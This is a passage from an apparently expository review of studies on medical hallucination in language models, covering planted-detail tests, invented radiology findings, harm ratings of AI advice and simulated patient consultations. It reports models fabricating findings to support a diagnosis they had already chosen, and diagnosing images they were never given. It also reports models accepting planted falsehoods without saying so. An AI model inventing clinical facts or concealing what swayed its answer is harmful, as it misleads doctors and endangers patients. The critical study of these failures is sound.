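Scepticism also conflicts with fidelity to the source. Hospitals want a summarising model to stick to the chart and an advising model to notice when the chart is wrong. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) tests this conflict by replacing the real treatment in a body of medical evidence with a nonsense word such as "blirbex", an unrelated drug, or an object such as a bowling ball. A model that relied strictly on the supplied evidence would report that the bowling ball was an effective treatment. A product that both summarises and advises needs different instructions for the two jobs, and I'm not aware of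 a single prompt that would serve for both.

Jung and Gonen note that web search helps in many cases because a made-up term returns no matches, which the model then reports. But a search for bixonimania would now return many results, including a Wikipedia page about the hoax, and many hospitals can't let a model send details from a patient's record to a search engine.

### Eleven models on seven tasks

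Planted details test one kind of error. Kim and colleagues, whose broad definition of medical hallucination came up earlier, also tested other kinds. In the current version of their study, they tested 11 models, seven general-purpose and four with extra training on medical text, on seven tasks covering medical reasoning and the retrieval of biomedical information.

The median share of answers free of hallucination was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical models. The reported test statistic implies that the general model scored higher in 27 of the 28 possible pairings of a general and a medical model. Scores for MedGemma, Google's family of medically trained models, ranged from 28.6% to 61.9%.

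Kim and colleagues also tried chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to write out intermediate steps before answering. This significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 87.6% to over 97%, cutting its errors by more than three-quarters.

Physicians then examined the remaining hallucinations and attributed 64% to 72% of them to failures of causal or temporal reasoning, and fewer to missing knowledge. In a temporal failure, for example, a model might blame an antibiotic started on Thursday for a rash that appeared on Monday. Antibiotics do cause rashes, so the model's general knowledge is sound, but this rash came before the drug. Further training on medical facts would not prevent this mistake, but having the model write out the dates before answering might, because the dates would then be next to the conclusion in the text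 it is extending.

This fits the gain from step-by-step reasoning. Kim and colleagues conclude that reliability comes from reasoning ability and broad knowledge acquired in large-scale training, not from narrow optimisation. The part about reasoning seems right to me for these tasks. The comparison between general and medical models is much weaker evidence, because the two groups differ in more than their medical training. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* also found several general models ahead of most medical ones, but it warns that such models differ in generation, training scale and overall capability, so the ranking can't show that medical training is ineffective.

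The fairer test compares a medical model with the same model before its medical training, and here the results are mixed:

- In *PhantomBench*, MedGemma 4B treated invented medical terms as real 47% of the time, against 90% for Gemma 3 4B, the general model it came from.
- BioMistral 7B went the other way, with 76% against 67% for the general Mistral model.
- On open-ended medical questions with no planted falsehood, physicians rated 15.4% of MedGemma 4B's answers inaccurate and 18.5% of Gemma's, according to *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*.

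Medical training can make a model more or less resistant to false details, depending on how developers do it, so a buyer can infer little about that resistance from a "medical" label.

Step-by-step reasoning also seems to help less with planted details than with Kim and colleagues' tasks. The reasoning models in *PhantomBench* were good at recognising that a term did not exist when asked directly, but poor otherwise. On its low reasoning setting, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B accepted 4% of invented terms when asked whether they existed and 55% when asked what they meant. Raising the setting to medium reduced the 55% to 41%, a much smaller improvement than changing the question produced. If the first reasoning step assumes the term is real, the later steps build on that false premise.

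Kim and colleagues also surveyed 70 clinicians. Of those who answered, 91.8% had encountered medical hallucinations and 84.7% thought they could harm patients. Neither percentage gives a whole number of people out of 70, so some respondents presumably skipped questions. The survey is small, and clinicians who had encountered the problem may have been more likely to reply.

### Traps in conversations and case reports

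The Medical Hallucination Benchmark (*MHB*; Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extended the planted-detail method to longer material. It contains 4,695 test items in two sets, one based on realistic medical conversations that OpenAI had collected for an earlier benchmark and the other on published case reports. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a trap into each item, using 14 types of trap, including non-existent drugs, fabricated guidelines and outdated treatments. Sixty licensed physicians at leading Chinese hospitals checked that each trap was plausible, false and consistent with the rest of the text.

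In one conversation, a user reports severe chest pain and sweating, and the assistant advises calling emergency services. In the altered version, the assistant instead says that stress or fatigue may be the cause and suggests resting at home, and the user asks for the best way to rest. The model under test writes the next reply, so it must correct advice that appears in the transcript as its own.

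The case reports are unaltered, and the false detail is in the question. One report describes a 45-year-old man with visible blood in his urine and an earlier diagnosis of cancer of the oesophagus. The question asks what the "CRHI" would be for this tumour and how it guides the choice between systemic and local treatment. No such index exists. A model that accepts the term has to decide what the letters stand for, make up a value and use that value to choose a treatment, so the invented abbreviation can affect whether the patient gets chemotherapy.

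| Model (2025 versions) | Criteria failed, conversations | Criteria failed, case reports |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 16.5% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.7% | 32.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 35.7% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.4% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 51.3% | 62.4% |

Llama 4 Scout had the highest failure rate in the conversations, at 79.3%. Across the conversations and case reports combined, Claude 4 Sonnet had the lowest, at 29.1%. Non-existent entities and fabricated sources misled most models in the conversations, while false factual claims caused the most failures in the case reports.

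These percentages, which Lu and colleagues call hallucination rates, are the proportion of marking criteria that the answers failed, not the proportion of answers that contained a hallucination. Each item has about four criteria, and some have little to do with invention. In the CRHI item, one of the three criteria requires the answer to discuss kidney function, so a reply that correctly rejected the index but left out kidney function would score a hallucination rate of 33%. DeepSeek-R1 marked the answers and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the traps. Both were also among the models tested, so small differences in the ranking mean little. Lu and colleagues did not grade the errors by severity.

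### Newer models and more realistic falsehoods

Some models have improved a good deal since these tests. BullshitBench puts 100 nonsense questions from five fields, including medicine, to more than 80 models. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that before the third quarter of 2025 models generally accepted such questions at least half the time, and that late that year Anthropic's models began to push back more than 70% of the time. According to Arena's account of the test, the Claude 4.5 and 4.6 series are far ahead of every other provider's models. Three language models, including one of Anthropic's, grade the answers and agree about 80% of the time.

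The medical evidence from 2026 is less encouraging. In Allaf and Ozcan's orthodontic study, Claude Opus 4.5 used a phrase expressing doubt in 42% of its answers to questions with a made-up element, the highest rate among the five models, while Llama 3.3 did so in 9%. Across all five, 27% of the answers to these questions could have changed treatment. The rate was similar whether the made-up element was the subject of the question (29%) or a passing detail in a realistic one (25%).

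A model can also respond to evidence that isn't there. In a Carnegie Mellon University experiment described in *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026), researchers asked Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini about a medical image without including it. The models made up a diagnosis in 18% of cases, drawing on assumptions about the patient's demographic group.

A reasonable objection to most of these tests is that nobody writes imaginary syndromes into a chart. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of such studies, classes Omar and colleagues' experiment as one that does not mimic real conditions, because the misrepresentation was deliberate. A 66% failure rate on cases built to deceive therefore doesn't show how often models mislead doctors in real consultations. But real errors may be harder for models to catch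 than invented ones. When a scribe turned a skin cream into an antihistamine, the wrong word was a real drug, so a model couldn't catch the error by noticing an unfamiliar term. It would have to see that the drug didn't fit the patient.

In later work from Mount Sinai, researchers took real discharge summaries and inserted one fabricated recommendation into each, such as advice to "drink cold milk" for a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus (HLTH, *Mount Sinai Study*, 2026). Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports that the nine models, tested with more than a million prompts, could repeat such claims as if they were true.

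Doctors may also have trouble telling when a false detail has influenced an answer. *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026) introduced MedMisBench, which takes medical questions with known answers and adds a plausible false claim supporting a wrong option. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) used part of it to compare the effects of fabricated evidence and bare assertion on three reasoning models. The kind of misleading context that swayed the models most was also the kind their answers disclosed least. Linzmayer and Elhadad could detect its influence reliably only by reading the models' full reasoning, which the companies behind the leading models withhold.

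## How invented findings lead to wrong diagnoses

Tests with planted details show whether a model accepts someone else's falsehood. To learn whether a model's own inventions accompany wrong diagnoses, researchers have to check the same answers for both. Two hospital groups have done this, one with medical images and one with written cases. Both used models that newer ones have since replaced, though later tests of image reading allow some comparison.

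### Findings that are not in the image

*Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* (von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues, 2026) tested seven image-reading models on 180 cases collected at University Hospital Aachen, 60 each of X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. For each case, two radiologists picked the single image that showed the problem most clearly. Between December 2024 and March 2025, each model was asked twice for the most likely diagnosis in every case, first with only the image and then also with the patient's age, sex and main complaint.

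Two radiologists compared the resulting 2,520 readings with the images. In 1,875 readings (74.4%), the model described something the image did not show. ChatGPT-4o, for example, reported a compression fracture in a normal spine scan. Only 436 readings (17.3%) gave the correct diagnosis.

| Model | Readings with an invented finding | Correct diagnoses | Described findings fit the stated diagnosis |
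|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 51.7% | 29.2% | 95.6% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 72.8% | 23.3% | 93.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 78.3% | 19.4% | 87.8% |
| Google Vision AI | 79.2% | 15.8% | 89.4% |
| Perplexity AI | 82.8% | 14.7% | 74.4% |
| LLaVA-Med | 73.6% | 10.6% | 65.6% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 82.5% | 8.1% | 50.6% |

As the last column shows, ChatGPT-4o nearly always described findings that would support its diagnosis if they were present. Comparing the findings with the diagnosis therefore does little to expose invented ones, so a reader has to check them against the image.

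Both results improved with the patient's details. Inventions fell from 1,026 of 1,260 readings (81.4%) to 849 (67.4%), and accuracy rose from 10.6% to 24.0%. (The paper prints 83.5% for the first figure, but its own counts give 81.4%.) The rise in accuracy may have caused the fall in inventions, rather than the reverse. In the chat records, the models often stated that symptoms or age had guided them and mentioned no feature of the image. A model can guess a likely disease from the complaint and then describe the signs that the disease usually produces. When the guess is right, many of those signs are in the image, so the invention count falls even though the model has not examined the image more carefully. The second prompt also differed from the first by asking which finding had led to the diagnosis.

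*Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* summarises an earlier study of GPT-4V that found the same dependence on text. The model's accuracy on 206 images was 8.3% without the patient's details and 29.1% with them.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose medical images they had not supplied, 200 times for each of five kinds of image. Its answers leaned heavily towards disease, with heart attacks, melanoma and carcinoma among the most common diagnoses. Four leading models of 2025 also kept, on average, 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on six standard image tests when the researchers withheld the images, because the questions themselves contained enough clues. Even the correct answers rested on visual features that did not exist, so a model can score well on diagnosis while inventing findings at a very high rate.

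Newer models read images better. On *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), a set of 50 hard cases, GPT-5 reached 30%. Gemini 3.0 Pro later reached 57%, against 83% for qualified radiologists, according to *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. A 2026 successor to the test has 200 cases and deducts marks for confident wrong answers. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that Claude Fable 5 led on that measure, while Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate. These tests score diagnoses and confidence, so they do not measure how many findings the newer models invent.

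### Why the correlation does not show cause

The second study used text only. *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025), from Xijing Hospital in Xi'an, used 67 difficult cases from printed Chinese casebooks, none of them available online. All the patients had gut symptoms, but in 42 cases the cause lay elsewhere, for example in the immune system or the blood. Seven models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each answered every case four times, listing several possible diagnoses and naming the most likely one. Physicians then compared all 1,876 answers with the records and marked any symptom, test or medicine that the model had made up.

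Invented details appeared in 685 answers (36.5%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet invented details least often, in 21.3% of its answers, and named the correct diagnosis most often, in 48.9%. Gemini 1.5 Pro invented details most often, in 62.7% of its answers, and was right in 24.6%. That is about the same as the 24.3% average of the 22 experienced gastroenterologists who took the same cases.

Across the study, accuracy tended to be lower when there were more invented findings (r = −0.458, p = 0.014). Squaring r gives about 0.21, so differences in invention account for roughly a fifth of the variation in accuracy.

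But Yang and colleagues calculated this figure from 28 points, one for each model in each round, so it compares models with one another. Weak models may invent more findings and diagnose worse for the same reason, without either causing the other. The p-value is also too low if it treats the 28 points as independent, because each model's four rounds are nearly repeats of one another.

The better test is whether the same model is wrong more often when its answer contains an invented finding. Yang and colleagues also checked this, using the phi coefficient, which is zero when two yes-or-no properties are unrelated. It ranged from 0 to 0.128 across the seven models. The link was significant only for GPT-3.5, and only when the researchers counted the whole list of possible diagnoses.

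A calculation shows how both results can hold. If an invented finding made no difference to the chance of a right answer within either model, pooling the 268 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the 268 from Gemini 1.5 Pro would still give 31% accuracy for answers with an invented finding and 41% for answers without one. The gap would appear only because more of the invented findings come from the weaker model.

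Models may also invent findings because they have already chosen a diagnosis. Yang and colleagues observed that models often made up details to substantiate a diagnosis. If a model settles on the diagnosis first, the invented details cannot have made it wrong. Among Claude 3.5 Sonnet's wrong answers, reviewers attributed 54.7% to misreading a key clue and 39.1% to ignoring one. Their list of causes had no category for invention, so they would have classified any error that began with a made-up symptom under another cause.

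Invented findings can still cause harm. The study scored only the model's own diagnosis, on single questions with no follow-up. If a doctor reads the answer, or a model later summarises it, the made-up symptom is presented to them as a fact about the patient.

### What an invention does to the value of a finding

How far an invented finding misleads a reader depends on the finding's likelihood ratio. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of patients with a certain complaint have a disease, and that a sign of the disease has a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.9. Of 1,000 such patients, 100 have the disease and 60 of them show the sign. Of the 900 without the disease, 90 show it. The disease is therefore present in 60 of the 150 patients with the sign, so finding the sign raises a patient's chance of having the disease from 10% to 40%. The sign's likelihood ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.1 = 6.

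Suppose a model writes the notes and reports the sign in everyone who has it, but also in one in ten people who don't. Of the 100 people with the disease, 40 lack the sign, so the model wrongly reports it in 4 of them, for a total of 64 reports. Of the 900 without the disease, 810 lack the sign, so the model wrongly reports it in 81, for a total of 171. The likelihood ratio drops to 0.64 ÷ 0.19, or about 3.4, and the chance of disease after a reported sign drops to 64 in 235, about 27%.

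Omissions can be added in the same way, for example by assuming that the model leaves out the sign for one in five people who have it.

| What the model does | Chance of disease if the note reports the sign | Chance of disease if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Reports accurately | 40% | 4.7% |
| Invents the sign in 1 in 10 who lack it | 27% | 4.7% |
| Omits the sign in 1 in 5 who have it | 40% | 5.9% |
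| Does both | 25% | 6.0% |

Inventions weaken a reported sign and leave its absence as informative as before. Omissions do the reverse. In general, if *s* is the sensitivity, *f* the share of healthy people with the sign, *i* the rate of invention and *o* the rate of omission, the likelihood ratio of a reported sign is

[*s*(1 − *o*) + (1 − *s*)*i*] ÷ [*f*(1 − *o*) + (1 − *f*)*i*].

The formula shows that invented findings do the most damage to the signs doctors trust most. With a specificity of 0.99 in the example, the likelihood ratio is 60 and the chance of disease is 87%. An invention rate of 1% halves the ratio to about 30. A rate of 10% cuts the ratio to below 6 and the chance of disease to about 39%. Healthy people so rarely have such a sign that even a few made-up reports can outnumber the real ones.

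These are averages over all patients with a reported sign. A doctor who does not know about the invented findings will estimate the probability at 40% when it is really 27%. The error is far larger for a patient whose sign the model made up, because that patient's probability is 4.7%, the same as for other patients who lack the sign.

The illustration also assumes that invented findings are random, which is probably too optimistic. In both hospital studies, the made-up details tended to fit the model's working diagnosis. Suppose a complaint of chest pain makes a doctor suspect a clot in the lung, and also leads the model to add a swollen calf. The doctor then counts the chest pain twice, once directly and once through the invented swelling.

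Real image-reading models can do much worse than the illustration. *HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) tested six models on 856 chest X-rays, using labels that software had extracted from radiologists' reports as the reference. In one of its three tests, the models had to say whether a named finding was present. Qwen2-VL, a small open model, said yes for 20.8% of the X-rays that had the finding and 11.2% of those that did not. A yes therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.9, which raises a 10% chance of the finding to only 17%.

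The error rate was misleading because the correct answer to 79% of the questions was yes. Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest error rate, 20.8%, but it tended to say yes whatever the image showed, and its sensitivity and specificity averaged 52.7%. An average of 50% gives a likelihood ratio of 1, which means the answer carries no information. LLaVA-NeXT scored exactly 50%. GPT-5.1 had a higher error rate, 29.8%, but it averaged 74.2% and was the most useful of the six models.

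Across all three tests, the models tended to add common findings and miss rare ones. They most often invented cloudy areas in the lung, fluid around it and an enlarged heart. They missed 75.0% of fractures and 71.2% of pneumothoraces (air trapped around a lung, which can need urgent drainage). On normal X-rays, GPT-5.1 reported something abnormal in 54.0% of readings and Gemini 3 Flash in 89.1%. Both figures are probably inflated because one test asked for a differential diagnosis even when there was nothing to diagnose, which invites speculation.

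Wang and Li also had the six models vote on each finding, which cut invented findings by up to 84.8% but increased omissions. Voting makes a reported finding more trustworthy, but it also makes the absence of a finding less trustworthy. It is therefore useful when an invented finding would send a healthy person to surgery, but poorly suited to detecting pneumothorax, which the models already miss most of the time.

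### Harm in the advice that follows

A wrong probability harms a patient only if it changes what somebody does. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents NOHARM, a test of which actions are recommended. It uses 100 real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, lightly altered to protect the patients. Three physicians rated each of 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, on a scale from 1 (dangerous to do) to 9 (dangerous to leave out). An error counts as severe only if all three gave the extreme rating. A language model compares each plan with the rated actions, and it agreed with physicians about as closely as they agreed with each other.

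In the version revised in 2026, the share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% for the best model to 24.6% for the worst, compared with 37% for a plan that recommended nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which the study defines as actions the model should have recommended but did not. The rest were wrong actions. In the first version, from December 2025, 76.6% were omissions and 23.4% were wrong actions. The difference between the versions is not reliable evidence of progress, because the score for recommending nothing also rose, from about 29% to 37%, so the scoring itself must have changed.

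One case shows how a model can recommend the wrong action. A 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, an immune therapy, and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised holding the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with the next infusion, more slowly and with protective drugs. Neither answer depended on invented information.

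NOHARM therefore measures harmful advice from all causes, of which invented findings are only one. An invented finding can lead a model to omit a needed test, as in the earlier example of the swollen knees. But Wu and colleagues gave the models accurate case descriptions and scored the actions the models proposed, so their results cannot show how many omitted tests resulted from a false finding.

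The grading was also strict, usually counting an action as missing if the plan implied it but did not state it. Many omissions concerned counselling or follow-up, which a doctor might add without prompting. The rates describe what could happen in cases chosen because they had puzzled a doctor, if someone treated the plan as complete.

In a trial within the same study, 101 physicians each wrote plans for six of the cases in April 2026: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI improved their scores, but they often left out sound recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. Plans combining both sets of recommendations would have scored higher than those of the physicians or the model alone. Doctors and models miss different things, so each can fill the other's gaps. An invented finding is harder for a second reader to correct than an omission,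 because the reader has to check it against the record.

### Three cases from one doctor

*When Clinical AI Hallucinates or Appears To* (Sun and Sun, 2026) describes what going back to the record involves. One of the two, a general practitioner in Shenzhen with more than thirty years' experience, kept notes for three months on using an AI assistant built into the hospital's office software. The doctor understood that it ran on a DeepSeek model, but Sun and Sun could not establish how the hospital had set it up.

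In the first case, a middle-aged patient felt persistently tired after taking moxifloxacin, an antibiotic. The assistant listed fatigue among the drug's known side effects and suggested what to monitor. The answer was correct and saved the doctor a search. Helpful answers like this were common.

The second patient was a teenager with a cold and G6PD deficiency, an inherited condition in which some medicines can destroy red blood cells. The assistant described the same drug as "not recommended" in one place and "generally safe" in another, citing mostly public web pages. The contradiction meant that at least one statement was misleading, so the doctor checked a trusted drug reference. If the assistant had given only one of the statements, in the same confident tone, the doctor would have had less reason to check.

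The third case involved an inpatient with a complex illness. The assistant ranked antiphospholipid syndrome, an immune disorder that causes blood clots, above acute transverse myelitis, an inflammation of the spinal cord. A team of hospital doctors and outside specialists favoured myelitis and treated it with steroids. After the doctor uploaded more records, the assistant justified its view with an MRI finding, "T2 hyperintensity at T12-L1", meaning an unusually bright area near the lower end of the spinal cord. The doctor did not remember this finding from the radiology reports and thought the assistant had invented it. A search of the records found similar wording in a neurologist's consultation note.

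None of the three cases contains a proven invented finding, and the last one is a false alarm. A false alarm still matters for diagnosis, because a doctor who has learned to distrust the assistant may reject a true finding, with the same effect on the patient as if the model had omitted it. Sun and Sun report that the disagreement was useful because it made the doctor recheck the reports and consult others, but that the doctor also had to use time meant for clinical reasoning to audit the assistant.

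This is one experienced doctor's account of one system, using cases chosen because they were instructive, so it can't show how often such problems occur. Sun and Sun propose that software should link every claim to its source and show the type of document, its author's role and its date. In the MRI case, that would have made the search unnecessary and helped the doctor judge how much weight to give the phrase, since a neurologist's note may record an independent look at the scan or repeat what someone else had said about it.

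## The same patient as a written case and as a conversation

In the hospital studies above, the models diagnosed from images and records that other people had compiled. To measure how much accuracy a model loses when it has to collect the facts itself, researchers give it the same patient twice, as a written case and as a consultation, and compare how often it reaches the reference diagnosis.

### Two thousand cases in four formats

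*An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models* (Johri, Jeong and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2025) describes CRAFT-MD, the experiment that set the pattern. It used 2,000 written cases. Of these, 1,800 came from American medical licensing questions in 12 specialties, 100 came from an online question bank on skin disease, and dermatologists wrote the other 100 for the study.

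For the conversations, a simulated patient was given the whole case but told to answer only the question asked, in one sentence and in lay language. The model under test asked one question at a time until it was confident enough to answer. The software then deleted the model's answer from the transcript and asked the model again for a diagnosis, either with four options or with none. Each case ran five times. When there were no options, GPT-4 judged whether the answer matched the reference diagnosis.

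The paper illustrates the method with a 55-year-old man in intensive care who has a sudden blistering rash. The written case mentions that he was wrapped tightly in blankets. That detail is there because it explains the rash, which comes from trapped sweat. In a conversation, the patient won't bring up the blankets unless a question leads to them.

GPT-4, in its November 2023 version, lost about 20 points when it had to ask:

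| What GPT-4 received | Correct with four options | Correct with no options |
|---|---|---|
| Written case | 82.0% | 48.6% |
| Whole conversation | 62.7% | 26.4% |
| Patient's first message only | 52.0% | 13.3% |
| Conversation condensed into a paragraph | 66.9% | 27.2% |

The other three models also lost accuracy. With options, GPT-3.5 lost 19 points, Mistral 7B lost 21, and LLaMA-2 7B, whose accuracy was already low, lost 8. The column without options is closer to practice, since clinicians aren't given four diseases to choose from. GPT-4 lost about half of its accuracy without options.

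In the single-turn comparison in the third row, GPT-4 had to diagnose from the patient's opening message alone. Asking questions raised its accuracy by 10.7 percentage points with answer options and 13.1 without. The smaller models gained much less, and Mistral 7B's accuracy with options fell slightly when it asked questions, from 44.8% to 42.6%. Dermatologists who read 180 of the conversations about skin disease judged that GPT-4 had obtained the complete relevant history in 71% of its conversations and Mistral in 9%.

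### Condensing the conversation

Johri and colleagues suspected that models struggle to combine facts scattered over many messages, perhaps because their training text contains tidy case descriptions more often than long dialogues. To test this, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite the patient's replies as one third-person paragraph, then asked the original model to diagnose from it.

This did not recover most of the loss, as it should have if scattering were the main problem. GPT-4 regained 4.2 of its 19.3 lost points with answer options, about a fifth, and 0.8 of 22.2 without them, which is indistinguishable from chance. Mistral 7B regained 8.7 of 21.1 points with options and none without them.

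The rest of the loss most likely occurred because the deciding facts never came up. A summary can't include the blankets if nobody asked about them. The test may somewhat understate the benefit of condensing, because the rewriting step used only the patient's side of the conversation, and a reply like "No, never" means little without its question. Condensing the conversation takes little effort and seems worth doing, but the gain will probably be small.

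### One record, used three ways

Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *MedRoundsQA*, controlled the comparison more tightly. They selected 1,387 cases in 17 specialties that a doctor could diagnose from text alone, drawing on two sets of exam questions and a collection of diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). GPT-4o sorted the details of each case into 24 fields, such as when the symptoms began, family history, smoking and examination findings. Three resident physicians then corrected the results against the original cases.

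The same record served as the written case, the simulated patient's script and the checklist for scoring the model's questions. This design keeps the patient, the available facts and the reference diagnosis the same in both formats. The formats differ in whether the model receives the facts or has to ask for them.

In the conversations, the models had up to 20 turns with a patient played by DeepSeek-Chat. They also started with a short chart note containing the examination and test results, so they didn't have to think of ordering tests. All fifteen still lost accuracy, by between 13 and 39 points. Six of them show the range:

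| Model | Correct from the record | Correct after a conversation | Points lost | Share of record collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 72.0% | 41.9% | 30.1 | 14.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.5% | 31.6% | 35.9 | 10.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.8% | 26.7% | 39.1 | 25.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.5% | 24.7% | 38.8 | 30.0% |
| HuatuoGPT (medical) | 60.6% | 35.9% | 24.8 | 37.2% |
| Phi-4 | 33.2% | 19.8% | 13.4 | 24.0% |

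Phi-4 lost the fewest points, mainly because it started so low, so comparing models by points lost can be misleading. It kept 60% of its accuracy, about the same share as Kimi K2.5, the most accurate model, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 39%.

A language model judged 90% to 99% of the questions relevant, yet across the fifteen models the questions collected only 10% to 37% of the filled-in fields. This can happen because a relevant question may not help distinguish between the conditions on the differential diagnosis. In one of the paper's cases, a 63-year-old heavy smoker had fatigue and confusion, and his chart note listed a blood sodium of 110. The normal range is roughly 135 to 145, so this result was low enough to explain the confusion and should have guided every later question. The model spent all 20 turns on general questions about his symptoms and habits and never gave a diagnosis.

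Collecting more of the record didn't reliably help. Kimi K2.5 collected 14% and did best, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 collected 30% and did much worse. The coverage figures are also doubtful. In a separate analysis of 300 cases, HuatuoGPT's questions covered less than 2% of the available fields in every category, compared with 37% in the main results. Mohamed and colleagues call the smaller figures a lower bound, but such a wide gap suggests that the method for matching questions to fields is unreliable.

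When the researchers raised the limit on turns, question relevance rose steeply and then levelled off, but accuracy stopped improving after 6 to 12 turns. Only HuatuoGPT clearly benefited from more turns. The extra turns mostly added questions of the same low value, and many conversations ended before the limit.

### Resident physicians at the same task

Three resident physicians questioned the same simulated patient about 60 difficult cases. They diagnosed 27, 29 and 31 correctly, an average of 48%. Five models averaged 27%, and the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got 19 right. The residents also needed fewer turns, averaging about 7 compared with the models' 12.

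The comparison was small, with only three doctors and 60 cases. It tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two medical models based on Llama 3, which were not the strongest models available. Kimi K2.5, which beat GPT-4o by 10 points in the main test, was not included, so a current model would probably narrow the gap.

A more important gap in the evidence is that nobody gave doctors both formats. The residents saw only conversations, and the dermatologists in Johri and colleagues' study saw only written cases, of which they got 86% to 87% right. Doctors must also lose some accuracy when they have to ask for the facts, since any interview misses things. Without a figure for that loss, we cannot tell how much of the models' 13 to 39 point loss is due to a weakness of the models and how much to having to ask.

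### What the grading model counts as right

When there are no answer options, a language model has to judge whether an answer matches the reference diagnosis. "Kidney stone" matches "nephrolithiasis", but the studies graded broader answers differently. Johri and colleagues' grader accepted them, so "lymphoma" counted as correct for Hodgkin's lymphoma, though it rejected answers more specific than the reference. Mohamed and colleagues' grader rejected a broader answer unless it could only mean the reference diagnosis. This difference is one reason not to compare accuracy figures between the two studies, although each study used the same rule for both formats.

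Both graders also marked an undecided answer as wrong. A model that wrote "appendicitis or gastroenteritis" would score zero, even if one of them was right. After a first conversation, though, a careful doctor often has two possible diagnoses left and orders a test to decide between them. The grading rule matters more for conversations than for complete records, because an undecided answer is more justified when the model has fewer facts.

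Mohamed and colleagues examined 943 wrong consultations by three models. In 40% of them, the model hedged or fell back on general advice about further tests. The researchers consider this a failure because the model had already collected enough evidence. In another 30%, the model never asked the few questions that reviewers thought decisive.

Graders also make mistakes. Mohamed and colleagues used GPT-4o as a grader, and it agreed with the majority of three residents on 88% to 90% of 200 held-out conversations. Johri and colleagues' grader agreed with a dermatologist on 93% of answers, but they checked it only on answers to written cases. Errors at these rates could obscure the smaller drops but could not produce a 30-point drop.

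The reference diagnosis can be wrong too. One of Mohamed and colleagues' examples of a model error involves a four-year-old boy with fever, a rash and a very high count of eosinophils, a type of white blood cell. The reference diagnosis is acute myeloid leukaemia. The model answered acute lymphoblastic leukaemia, and they criticise it for committing too early. But the abnormal cells in the boy's bone marrow tested positive for four B-cell markers (CD19, CD10, CD22 and CD20) and negative for myeloperoxidase, the standard marker of the myeloid type. That pattern fits the model's answer, so the reference is probably wrong.

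An error like this lowers the score in both formats, so it has little effect on the size of the drop. But it does make the absolute figures somewhat too low.

### How the patient talks

Because the record was fixed, Mohamed and colleagues could also change the patient's manner without changing the illness. They instructed the simulated patient to speak like someone at one of six levels of education, from a person who cannot read to a health professional. Other versions varied the patient's English, occupation and mood.

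Accuracy rose with the patient's education for every model tested, by about 7 to 8 points from the lowest level to the highest. Broken English lowered accuracy substantially, and patients in manual jobs did worse than professionals. Mood had only a modest effect, which varied by model. In one pair of conversations about the same case of heart failure, the less educated patient talked about eating too much salt, and the model settled on a vague stomach complaint. The more educated patient mentioned rapid weight gain and swelling, which prompted the model to ask about breathlessness when lying down, a typical sign of heart failure, and it reached the right diagnosis.

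The patients differed in more than wording. The patient with an elementary education was instructed to answer in one to three sentences and the health professional in five to eight, so the more educated patients also volunteered more facts per turn. Patients at the top two levels could also suggest diagnoses. In the sample line, the graduate asks whether the pain could be cholecystitis, an inflamed gallbladder. The patient's script left out the diagnosis, but the language model playing the patient could often work it out from the rest. Some of the 7 to 8 points may therefore come from patients suggesting the correct diagnosis to the doctor.

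In other respects the simulation is too easy. A simulated patient has perfect access to the record, whatever its education, while real patients forget things and get dates wrong. *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) points out that real patients also often describe symptoms vaguely and leave out important details unless asked, and that earlier simulators varied how patients speak and remember but not how specific they are. The true effect of education could be larger or smaller than 7 to 8 points, and experiments with real people, covered in a later section, are a better guide.

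The simulated patient also had instructions to reply "I am not sure about that" when asked about a symptom missing from the record. A real patient without a fever would say no, which can rule out a disease. Good questions for excluding conditions therefore gave both models and residents less information than they would have in a clinic.

Which model plays the patient seems to matter little. When GPT-4o played the doctor in 100 cases, its accuracy was 30% with DeepSeek-Chat as the patient, 31% with GPT-4o and 29% with Claude.

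### Newer models and other cases

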